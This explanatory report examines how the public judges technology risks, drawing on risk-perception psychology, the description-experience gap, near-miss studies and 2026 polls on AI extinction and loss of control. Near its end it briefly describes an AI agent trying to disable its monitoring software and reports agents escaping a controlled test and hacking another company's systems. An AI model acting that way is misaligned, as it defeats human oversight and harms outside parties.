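Nuclear accidents are a harder test because the harm was real, although most of the people polled had only seen it on television. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, opposition to nuclear power rose and stayed higher in Germany and Switzerland, according to *Reconciling nuclear risk*. In Sweden, France and Britain the change was smaller or didn't last, and many supporters took in the news and still supported nuclear power. The accident therefore had quite different effects on people who started with different opinions.

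All of this concerns views of nuclear power itself. No known research shows that a nuclear accident changed people's views of an unrelated technology. A US study, *The impact of accident attention, ideology, and environmentalism on american attitudes*, could reveal spillover in the other direction, because it surveyed an online panel about nuclear energy in early 2010, again after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that year, and again just after Fukushima. Any change in opinion between the first two surveys could have been a reaction to the oil spill.

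A bad experience with one technology could make people more wary of the next, or less. An oil spill could make people suspicious of all big energy projects, or it could make nuclear power look clean by comparison. Someone who is sick of social media might distrust chatbots, or might like them better because they seem to have no advertising, influencers or arguments with strangers.

### Do people who regret social media fear AI?

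Many young people regret social media. Willison (2025) quotes Jon Haidt and Zach Rausch on a Harris Poll that asked 1,006 Americans aged 18 to 27 whether they wished various products had never been invented. Half said yes for X (formerly Twitter), 47% for TikTok, 43% for Snapchat, 37% for Facebook and 34% for Instagram, compared with fewer than 20% each for YouTube, Netflix and the internet. The Express Tribune's *Gen Z surprisingly wish TikTok was never invented*, apparently describing the same poll, adds that 29% thought social media had harmed them personally and 52% thought it had benefited their lives.

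No known survey relates people's answers about whether social media harmed them, or whether they regret it, to their views on AI. The polls in which Americans rate both social media and AI compare averages, and the regret poll, as Haidt and Rausch describe it, was about existing platforms. Two studies come close, but their results suggest different answers.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Fatigue and Depressive Symptoms Among Chinese University Students*, surveyed 1,108 first- and second-year students at one university in Fujian. They measured social media fatigue with five statements about feeling drained, distracted or unable to relax because of social media, and anxiety about AI with 21 statements. Students who reported more fatigue also reported more anxiety about AI.

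Wu and colleagues propose that students worn out by social media have less energy left for the next thing they must adapt to, an explanation that involves neither learning nor transfer. That is plausible, because 14 of the 21 statements were about learning to use AI or losing jobs to it. A tired student may well dread mastering another tool without thinking it dangerous. Wu and colleagues also admit that a gloomy state of mind could raise both scores, and they surveyed everyone only once.

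For *The darker side of positive AI attitudes*, Montag and Elhai (2025) surveyed 1,048 German adults. Among those who used social media, people with more "problematic" use, meaning use that resembles an addiction, were more likely to trust AI and to think that it will benefit humankind. This seems to be the reverse of a bad experience making people wary. The correlation was 0.27 for men and 0.12 for women, after allowing for age. Fear of AI, measured with statements such as "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind", had a weak positive correlation with problematic use in men (0.11) and almost none in women (0.02).

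Both studies may be right, because feeling exhausted by social media is different from being unable to stop using it. Heavy users may also be people who like technology of every kind, a possibility Montag and Elhai raise. Neither study measures regret, and a person who scores high on problematic use could either wish the apps had never existed or be content with them.

My best guess from results like these is that social media makes some people slightly warier of AI. That effect is too small and uncertain to explain why AI and social media get similar ratings in polls.

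### Harm at work

Losing a job to a machine is a more serious harm than a bad evening on TikTok, and a better test of whether bad experiences have lasting effects. No survey appears to have asked workers displaced by robots what they now think of AI. Surveys of current workers can't fill this gap because they leave out people who lost their jobs and never found another. This may partly explain why Busemeyer and colleagues found that workers who used computers more felt slightly safer, since those who fared worst with computers may have left the workforce.

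The closest substitute for direct evidence is research on people whose jobs are exposed to AI. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues surveyed 3,049 adults in the United States and Canada to find out why women are more sceptical of AI than men (Hedrih, 2026, *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*). Women were about 11% more likely than men to see AI's risks as outweighing its benefits (Northeastern Global News, 2026, *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men*).

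Borwein and colleagues tested two explanations for the gender gap in attitudes to AI. The first was that women dislike risk more in general, which the researchers measured by offering people a choice between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. The two options are worth the same on average, so anyone who prefers the certain money is avoiding risk. The second was that women stand to lose more from AI, which the researchers judged from people's education and field of work. They concluded that both contribute to the gap.

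An experiment in the same survey suggests that uncertainty also contributes to the difference between men's and women's support for AI. Participants read about a company adopting generative AI, and the researchers varied the probability that this would be good for its workforce overall. Men and women supported the plan about equally when the benefit was certain, but women's support fell faster as it became less likely.

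In this research, exposure means having a job that software could do. A bookkeeper with such a job has reason to worry about the future but may never have been harmed by software. Caltech dates the survey to November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, when few people could have lost work to it. Borwein and colleagues therefore show that expected harm is associated with wariness, but leave open whether past harm is.

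### Distrusting the machine or its owner

A bad experience may also teach people that companies behave badly, rather than that a technology is bad. In *Motivations, Barriers, and the Potential of AI in Physical Activity Apps*, one older American had struggled to make ChatGPT do what they wanted and complained about its limits. Another wanted to know who was behind AI, mentioned Zuckerberg and Musk, and asked whether these were people to trust on other things. A better chatbot might satisfy the first person, but probably not the second.

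Distrust of companies has affected views of other technologies. Studies covered in the review *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* found that people who trusted business leaders or regulators viewed nanotechnology differently than those who didn't, and that people who trusted food companies saw less risk in using nanotechnology in food. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes Americans who worried about AI in the hands of companies they didn't trust, such as Facebook. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, respondents generally expected AI to raise companies' profits, but few expected it to raise wages or increase hiring. People can expect this and still think AI works very well.

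The two kinds of distrust lead to different predictions. If Ana learned from her years on Instagram that Meta puts profit before its users, she should be suspicious of Meta's chatbot and less so of one from a public library. If she learned that software which adapts to her preferences will exploit them, she should be suspicious of both. The regret poll is weak evidence that people don't condemn such software as a whole. TikTok and YouTube both recommend videos by algorithm, but more than twice as many young Americans wished TikTok had never existed as wished the same of YouTube.

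Researchers can separate reactions to an AI from reactions to whoever runs it by keeping the AI the same and changing the operator. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, a study of police AI with 4,200 people that varied whether a local sheriff or the FBI used it. A similar experiment could describe the same chatbot as the product of a social media company, a university or an unknown start-up, and test whether people who regret social media react most strongly when the social media company makes it.

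### Could a bad experience last for decades?

Economists have modelled how personal history can affect judgement for a very long time. In *Depression Babies* (2011), Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used surveys of American households from 1960 to 2007 to study "experience effects". People who had lived through poor stock market returns were less willing to take financial risks, less likely to own shares, and expected lower future returns. These patterns held after accounting for age, year, wealth and income.

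They treated each person's experience as a weighted average of the stock market's returns in every year of that person's life. The weight on a year that was *k* years ago is:

weight = (age − *k*)^λ ÷ the sum of (age − *k*)^λ over all the years of the person's life

The number λ (lambda) sets how quickly the weight given to an experience falls as it gets older. If λ is 0, every year counts equally. If λ is 1, the weight falls in a straight line from last year back to birth. Malmendier and Nagel estimated a somewhat faster decline.

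If the weight of each year of experience falls in a straight line back to birth, last year makes up 4% of a 50-year-old's experience, and a year three decades ago makes up 1.6%. A crash 30 years ago therefore counts about two-fifths as much as a recent one. For a 25-year-old, last year makes up 8%, so a recent event affects them about twice as much as it affects a 50-year-old. If views of technology worked like this, a bad decade of social media would affect people who were 20 at the time more than their parents, and it would still have some effect on them at 50.

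The approach also partly avoids the problem of separating age, period and cohort effects. Malmendier and Nagel measured the returns each cohort had lived through, and the differences in those returns between cohorts change from year to year in a way that age and calendar year can't explain.

The model may not apply to technology. Experience with shares or bonds affected decisions about the same type of asset, much as using one chatbot might affect how someone judges the next. Facebook and AI are less alike, so experience with one may have less effect on judgements of the other.

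Testing whether a bad experience with one technology makes people wary of the next would require a yearly measure of how good or bad people's experiences with technology were, and no standard one exists. Researchers could build a rough measure from surveys about harm and regret. They would also need people whose experiences differed for reasons other than their own choice. Facebook's early history offers a possible case, since the company opened the site to American colleges in stages from 2004. Researchers could ask former students about AI and compare those whose colleges got Facebook early with those whose colleges got it late. However, nearly everyone could join by the end of 2006, so the groups' access would differ by only a year or two, and the study would need a very large sample to find any effect.

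Surveying the same people for years can show whether the effect of a bad experience fades. Solar Daily reports on a Japanese panel surveyed ten times in the nine years after Fukushima about food from the affected areas. At first, people avoided the food mainly out of anxiety about radiation. Critical thinking, which limited that anxiety, was relatively weak at first and grew stronger over time. A survey taken in the months after a scandal over social media or AI could therefore be a poor guide to what people will think ten years later.

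## How do people judge a danger that they have never experienced?

Most people who turned against nuclear power after Fukushima had seen the accident only on television, but nobody has seen an AI system escape human control and cause a catastrophe, even on the news. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge dangers they know little about, mostly using hazards other than AI. People seem to judge such a danger by its character, by how easily they can picture it and by how they feel about the technology. Years of safe use may also lead them to underestimate a rare harm.

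### Dread and unfamiliarity

Cars kill many people but worry the public less than some technologies that kill very few. *How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff et al., 1978) investigated why by surveying members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic group, and their spouses about 30 activities and technologies. Participants judged the benefits and risks of each one and rated it on nine qualities, including whether people take the risk by choice, whether it is new, how well scientists understand it, how much control people have over it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

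Participants rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of the scale on every undesirable quality. They saw its risks as involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar and catastrophic. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but participants found them more familiar and less risky, and dreaded them less.

Researchers call this method the psychometric paradigm. Many of the qualities rise and fall together, so two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, can summarise most of them. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes a map of hazards along these dimensions, based on later studies. A hazard is high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and unfair in who bears the risk. It is high on unfamiliarity if it is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science.

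Laypeople's ratings of risk depended mostly on dread. The more they dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed annual deaths much more closely. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd among 30 hazards, while experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh.

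The link between dread and perceived risk is partly circular, since anyone who thinks a hazard is very dangerous has a reason to dread it. The link also doesn't show that laypeople were wrong. Someone who is more troubled by one accident that kills 1,000 people than by 1,000 car crashes that kill one person each can have the arithmetic right and care about more than the number of deaths.

Slovic also argues that people treat an accident as a signal of what might come next. A train crash can kill many people and cause little public alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause great alarm, because people take it as a sign that experts don't have the technology under control. If people see AI the way they see nuclear reactors, a minor incident could worry them more than its damage would justify, or it could alert them early to a real problem.

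### Where does AI belong on the map?

AI may belong near nuclear power on the map, among the hazards that people dread and find unfamiliar. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* describes it as typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability, but bases this on other researchers' work, not on new ratings. "AI" may also be too broad a label for one point on the map, since it covers both spelling correction and autonomous weapons, much as "radiation" covers both X-rays and reactors.

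The most detailed ratings of AI come from *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, by Philipp Brauner and colleagues. The study used the psychometric approach but did not ask about dread or familiarity, so its results can't place AI on Slovic's map. It compared members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany. Each person rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 (will not happen, or low risk) to +100 (will happen, or high risk).

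| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Personal risk: experts | Personal risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |
| knows everything about me | 35 | 44 | 74 | 61 |
| supervises our private life | 61 | 56 | 65 | 67 |

Compared with the experts, the public thought AI was much more likely to destroy humanity or escape control. However, only about 25 experts rated each statement, and they did so before the AI systems of 2026 existed. Across all 71 statements, the experts saw less risk than the public (19 versus 35) and more benefit (15 versus −5).

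The public rated surveillance as a greater personal risk than the end of humanity, and this doesn't seem to be only because they thought surveillance was far more likely. Brauner and colleagues also asked how positive or negative each development would be if it came true, which should remove probability from the answer. The public still rated supervision of private life lower, at −51, than the destruction of humanity, at −43. On a scale from useless to useful, the destruction of humanity averaged −29, not very far from the middle.

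The many Germans who seemed nearly indifferent to extinction were probably giving quick answers that mostly expressed a general feeling about AI as they rated 15 short statements on several scales. Brauner and colleagues accept that their method captures feelings more than careful thought. The experts' answers of −81 for destruction and −67 for supervision are easier to take literally.

Worry about AI depends on the person as well as the hazard. *Latent Profiles* sorted 5,255 US adults into four groups by their answers about AI, and put 29% of them in a group it labels "Extreme Alarm". Groups that were more alarmed about AI also rated speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers as worse in their own communities. People in the more alarmed groups may generally see the world as more dangerous, or they may be readier to pick the strongest answer on any survey.

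### How easily a danger comes to mind

In the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. They called this mental shortcut the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things are easier to recall, but so are things that are vivid or covered in the news.

Slovic and his colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers first told them the true figure for one cause. Participants overestimated dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated less dramatic ones such as diabetes. They thought homicide killed about as many people as strokes, which actually killed about 11 times as many.

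People can also find it easy to imagine a danger that has never happened. In the 1970s, biologists publicly raised concerns about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. According to one account from the period, people at first praised the scientists for their sense of responsibility. Then the debate grew heated, the most frightening scenarios got the widest publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

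Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, Hertwig and Wulff (2021) cite research in which people who imagined committing an armed robbery and getting arrested rated those events as more likely. They also describe a "reiteration effect", in which people grow more confident in a claim when they hear it repeatedly, whether or not it is true.

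Availability could therefore make an AI catastrophe seem more likely, since films and news stories give people plenty to imagine. Brauner and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from an analysis of newspaper headlines, which found more coverage of AI, and more negative coverage, after ChatGPT's release. But they also cite a 2017 study of three decades of *New York Times* coverage of AI, which found that it was more positive than negative.

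Availability could also lower people's estimates. Someone who can't picture how a computer program could hurt anyone may conclude that it can't, and an AI with unintended aims is harder to picture than a plane crash. When Pew asked Americans what "AI" brought to mind, only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, so most people don't think first of the AI in films.

### Why liking a technology makes it seem safer

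The affect heuristic is the habit of judging a technology by how one feels about it. People who like a technology tend to think its benefits are large and its risks small, and people who dislike it tend to think the reverse. In reality, high benefits often go with high risks, because people tend to give up things that are dangerous and useless. Surgery and cars, for example, are both useful and dangerous.

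In Brauner and colleagues' data on AI, the German public's ratings of risk and benefit had a correlation of −0.64, so people who saw more risk tended to see less benefit. Among experts the correlation was −0.30. Experts may judge risks and benefits more separately, although many of them build AI for a living and could have feelings of their own about it.

A correlation between disliking AI and judging it risky can't show that feeling drives the judgement, since people who think AI is dangerous have good reason to dislike it. Experiments by Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues are better evidence. In one, participants who read that a technology such as nuclear power had high benefits often came to think its risks were lower, though they had learned nothing new about the risks. In another, the tendency to see high benefit and low risk together grew stronger when participants had to answer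 quickly.

In a trial by Haslberger and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT became less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity. The affect heuristic, which is the tendency to see less danger in things one likes, may help to explain this. Most of these users found ChatGPT useful, which may have made them like it more, but the researchers did not measure liking separately.

Benefits may also count for more than risks in people's overall opinion of AI. In Brauner and colleagues' data, perceived benefit had about twice the influence of perceived risk among the public and three times among the experts. Dolan (2025), in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, quotes Brauner's conclusion that developers who want people to accept AI may do better to point to its benefits than to reduce its risks. But if the affect heuristic is at work, advertising AI's benefits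 could make people feel safer without reducing the actual risks.

### Reading about a rare event and sampling it

People learn about most dangers from descriptions or from experience. A parent can read that one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a vaccination, while a doctor can vaccinate hundreds of children and see none. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested whether people choose differently depending on how they learned the odds.

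In one experiment, 100 students in Israel chose between gambles. Half the students read the odds on a screen, for example that a gamble carried a 10% chance of losing 32 points. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons. Each press showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble, and students could press as often as they liked before choosing one button to play for real money. One point was worth two cents.

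| The gamble | The alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
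| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |

The gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 most resembles a rare danger. Most students who read about the large loss gave up three points to avoid it, while most who sampled took the risk. Rare prizes attracted more of the students who read about them than of those who sampled. Each percentage comes from only 25 people, and the difference in the last row could be due to chance.

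People who read the odds overweighted rare events, meaning they behaved as if those events were more likely than they were, while people who sampled underweighted them. Overweighting matches prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's influential account of how people choose between risks. Hertwig and colleagues argued that decisions from experience needed a separate theory.

### Did the students just stop too early?

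Students who sampled pressed the buttons a median of 15 times in total for each pair of gambles. With so few presses, 78% of them saw the rare event less often than expected from its true odds. All 12 students who saw the 32-point loss less often than expected chose to gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that the students' choices could be explained almost entirely by the unrepresentative samples they had seen, from which they reasoned normally. A student who had never seen the big loss was choosing between a certain loss and what looked like no loss at all, so the gamble looked better. When Fox and Hadar reanalysed the original data, prospect theory correctly predicted 27% of choices using the true odds, but 69% using the frequencies that each student had actually seen. In a new experiment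 with 46 students, participants' estimates of the odds closely matched what they had seen.

Later evidence partly supports both sides. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Choices made after reading a description differed from those made after sampling by about 20 percentage points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, but by much less when both options were gambles. Small samples were the largest cause of this gap. People sampled a median of 20 times, and in 36% of cases they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes.

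Wulff and colleagues then looked at choices by people whose samples closely matched the true odds. The gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data, so small samples can't be the only cause. But these choices were a small part of the total, and the size of the remaining gap varied a lot between problems. Barron and Ursino (2013) also argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that sampling error doesn't fully explain why people underweight rare events.

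One possible explanation for the rest is that people give more weight to what they saw last, and a rare event is unlikely to be among the last few things they saw. In the original experiment, the second half of each student's presses predicted 75% of choices, while the first half predicted only 59%. But Wulff and colleagues report that only ten of the 21 studies that looked for this effect found it.

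The dispute over whether people weigh frequencies correctly matters less for very rare dangers, because someone who has never seen a harm has no frequency to weigh.

### Fifty uses without harm

Suppose a device harms its user in 1% of uses, each use being independent of the others. The probability of getting through 50 uses unharmed is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, which is about 0.605. If 1,000 people use the device 50 times each, their experiences will look roughly like this:

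| Harms in 50 uses | People | Rate of harm in their own record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 605 | 0% |
| One | 306 | 2% |
| Two or more | 89 | 4% or more |

Nobody's own record shows the true rate of 1%. About 60% of people have seen no harm and might conclude that the device is safe, while everyone else has a record that overstates the danger. The two groups could keep disagreeing even though each describes its own experience accurately. They could find the true rate only by pooling their records, which contain about 500 harms in 50,000 uses.

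Fifty safe uses are still evidence that a device is safe, though they are much stronger evidence against common harms than against rare ones. Suppose Nadia thinks it equally likely that the device harms people in 1% of uses and that it never does. She would see 50 safe uses in a row 60.5% of the time if the device is harmful and every time if it isn't, which is a likelihood ratio of about 0.6. The probability she gives to the device being harmful should therefore fall from 50% to 38%. If she had been worried about harm in 10% of uses instead, her safe record would be very strong evidence against that rate, because it would happen only about once in 200 times.

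Hertwig and Wulff give the example of a vaccine that causes a seizure in two of every 10,000 children. A doctor would have to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing at least one seizure, and about 23,000 to be 99% sure of it. A doctor who relies on personal experience and a parent who has read about seizures may therefore disagree about its risk, even though both know the vaccine well.

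The long period without an eruption may explain why nearly 800,000 people live in the danger zone around Mount Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944. A rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that tomorrow will be safe by adding one to the number of safe days so far and dividing by the total number of days plus two. After 20 quiet years, that chance is above 99.9%. Yet the same rule gives only about a 40% chance that the next 30 years will pass without an eruption. The rule is too crude to forecast eruptions, but it shows how someone who correctly expects each day to be safe can still underestimate the danger over decades.

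Experience can also make people too cautious. A cat that burns itself on a hot stove may avoid cold ones too, and so never learn that they are safe. But the caution may not last if people have to keep taking the risk. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study in which young drivers drove more carefully for at least two months after a severe collision. In the third month they took more risks again, though still fewer than before the crash.

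### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) found that people treated near misses much like successes, even though a near miss should teach them that the danger is real. Students, as well as NASA staff and contractors, rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and quite differently after a failure.

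In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss made riskier choices than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that such people feel safer without necessarily thinking that failure has become less likely, which would fit the affect heuristic.

Escaping a disaster by chance seems to make experts less cautious, as it does the public. Newswise describes a study in which members of the public and specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters chose how much insurance to buy and whether to evacuate before a hurricane. In both groups, people who had already escaped a disaster by chance bought less insurance and were less willing to evacuate.

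Becoming bolder after escaping a disaster isn't always a mistake. If a flood barrier held, residents have evidence that it works and can reasonably feel somewhat safer. But they learn nothing about how well their town would survive a direct hit from a storm that missed it by changing course. People who see only that nothing happened can't tell whether luck or a safeguard prevented the disaster.

A near miss can make people either more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied decisions about hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. It found that people took more risks after an escape they saw as a disaster that did not occur, but took more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that nearly occurred. Dillon's *Close encounters*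 attributes the difference to whether the event makes the system look resilient or vulnerable. For example, when a tree falls beside a house, people may conclude either that the house is in a lucky spot or that the next tree could land on the roof.

Real evacuations don't always follow this pattern. Dillon notes that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied people in South Carolina who had fled Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which struck North Carolina instead. The false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave when Hurricane Fran arrived later that year.

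### Applying this to AI

None of the experiments on sampling or near misses involved AI, so applying their results to AI is an inference. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day for two years will have seen about 7,300 answers, some of them wrong but none catastrophic. If people learn about AI as the students learned about the buttons, they will tend to give too little weight to serious harms that they have not encountered in their own use.

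The comparison with the buttons is also flawed, because the students sampled the same button that they later played. Today's chatbot is not the future system that people fear losing control of, so even a very large sample of its safe answers is little evidence about that system. Those answers could still make a person feel sure that the future system is safe.

People get their descriptions of AI's dangers from films, news reports and public statements. Laboratory experiments suggest that people give too much weight to rare events that they read about, so reading about an AI catastrophe could make someone worry more than the odds justify. But participants in those experiments were told the odds. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, or even whether it is low, so nobody can say that people who worry about it are giving it too much weight. Hertwig and Wulff say that research on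 the gap between learning from description and learning from experience can offer no guidance where people have neither experience of a danger nor a description of its probabilities. They give the example of the first reports of COVID-19, when doctors had to ask whether the new virus was more like a common cold or more like MERS, a much deadlier disease. People who ask whether AI is more like social media or nuclear weapons are in much the same position.

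Safe use of AI and frightening stories about it probably affect the same person at the same time, with safe use reducing worry and the stories increasing it. Which has more effect may depend partly on which comes first. Hertwig and Wulff report that a warning carries more weight at the start of a series of decisions than after a run of safe experiences. If this applies to AI, someone who heard a serious warning about misalignment before first using a chatbot should be more worried than someone who heard it after two years of safe use. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning the order, but no known study has done so.

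Reports of AI misbehaviour could affect people the way near misses do. Suppose a company announces that during a test an AI agent tried to switch off the software monitoring it, and that engineers noticed and stopped it. One reader may conclude that the safeguards work, and another that the company nearly lost control of a system whose behaviour it had not predicted. If Tinsley and colleagues' results carry over to AI, the first reader will become more relaxed about AI and the second more cautious. To judge who is right, they would need to know whether the engineers had a reliable way to catch such behaviour or noticed it by luck.

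## How do people weigh warnings that AI could escape human control?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Neither company noticed at first, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, another leading AI developer, because he thought the technology could eventually threaten humanity's existence. The same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on rival companies to slow down together. Five polls from that month show how Americans saw the danger amid these warnings.

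### Opinion in September 2026

Quinnipiac University published a poll on 30 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a poll of more than 2,000 adults by the news outlet Politico. Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults, and *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) covers the network's own poll.

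| Poll | The danger | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 73% concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |
| Politico | About two-thirds see at least a "moderate" chance that AI could destroy humanity | 48% pause development |
| AP-NORC | About 80% call it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control | 64% say AI is developing too fast |
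| Reuters/Ipsos | 73% say AI companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm | 55% call slowing down good, 13% bad |
| CBS News | Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Slow down, but don't stop |

Only the CBS News question is specifically about AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac's phrase "threaten human survival" would also cover terrorists who use AI to make a weapon. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% worried more about human misuse of AI and 33% about autonomous agents. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least a quarter of Americans had that concern but worried more about misuse than about autonomous agents.

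The AP-NORC figure measures how many people think it important to keep AI under control, so it doesn't show that 80% expect AI to escape. Someone can think it very important that a dam holds and still think it very unlikely to break. About as many people wanted the government to protect the workforce, but only about half rated promoting innovation as highly.

In the Reuters poll, 69% of people said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development, but the September warnings may not have changed many minds. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% to 39% in a month, which is within the poll's margin of error. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Both questions are mostly about ordinary effects of AI, though, so a person could have become more afraid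 of future systems without changing either answer.

### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters have asked Americans about extinction from AI in many ways, and the share expressing concern ranges from about one in sixteen to about three-quarters. In July 2023, before most of the warnings above, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) found that three in four Democrats and Republicans already believed AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race. Quinnipiac's 73% may therefore not be a response to the events of 2026, since a similarly mild question got much the same answer three years earlier.

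| What people said | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence | About 75% | Axios, July 2023 |
| Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac, September 2026 |
| At least a "moderate" chance that AI could destroy humanity | About 65% | Politico, September 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% | YouGov, spring 2026 |
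| Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | The Argument, summer 2026 |
| "Almost certain" that AI could wipe us out | 17% | Politico, September 2026 |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% | YouGov, August 2025 |
| AI is one of the country's top two issues | 6% | The Argument, summer 2026 |

Changes in opinion can't account for most of the spread between the polls, which are up to three years apart, because The Argument got both 27% and 6% from the same people in the same week. It is easy to agree that something "could" happen, because almost anything could. AI scores much lower when people have to rank it against other dangers, such as nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and pandemics (26%). It also came behind a meteor or asteroid (22%), which is a very rare event but has a clear mechanism.

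Even the word "concerned" has more than one meaning. YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were that AI "will cause the end of the human race". A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post on a forum for people interested in effective charity, called this wording ambiguous. People may report how concerned they are given how probable they think extinction is, or they may report how terrible it would be. On the second reading, it's odd that anybody says they aren't concerned at all, as 23% apparently did in November 2023.

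The Politico question, as Landymore describes it, was about the chance that AI could destroy humanity. His headline describes the majority of Americans as "terrified", and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) also presents what seems to be the same result as fear. But a person who calls the chance moderate is not necessarily afraid.

Wording also affects support for a pause. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology is safe. Politico found 48% support for a pause, and Quinnipiac found 30% support for stopping when it also offered the choice of slowing down. People who want something done will often accept the strongest measure if it is the only one offered.

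All of these questions mention the danger to respondents. People asked to name dangers themselves may never bring up extinction, and the best figures on that come from AI researchers, whose answers are below.

### Why does misuse worry people more than misalignment?

Quinnipiac did not ask people why they were more concerned about human misuse. Misuse may worry them more because it resembles harms they already know. Fraudsters moved from the telephone to email, companies sold their customers' data, and governments read private messages. No earlier machine that people owned pursued aims of its own, so they may have little besides films to draw on when they judge the risk of misalignment.

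Some survey results suggest that people worry more about familiar harms than about catastrophe or loss of control. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 83% of Americans were concerned about personal privacy and 76% about government surveillance, but only 41% about a technology ending the human race. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked voters whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or falling out of human control, and they leaned towards economic disruption. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders, said his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. He also brought up the *Terminator* films and said that "people relate to that".

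This evidence is ambiguous because the familiar harms are also the ones already happening with AI. A person with no memory of phone fraud or data brokers could look at today's deepfakes and reach the same ranking. To support the hypothesis, researchers would need to show that people harmed by earlier technologies, such as victims of online fraud, were more likely than others to choose misuse. No known survey has shown this.

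There are other explanations that don't need past technology at all:

- People may simply think worse of humans than of machines, as Manoli and colleagues' participants did.
- Many people think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. If they are right, only its user could have bad intentions.
- Quinnipiac's first option is very broad. It takes in criminals, armies, governments and companies, while the second takes in only autonomous agents.

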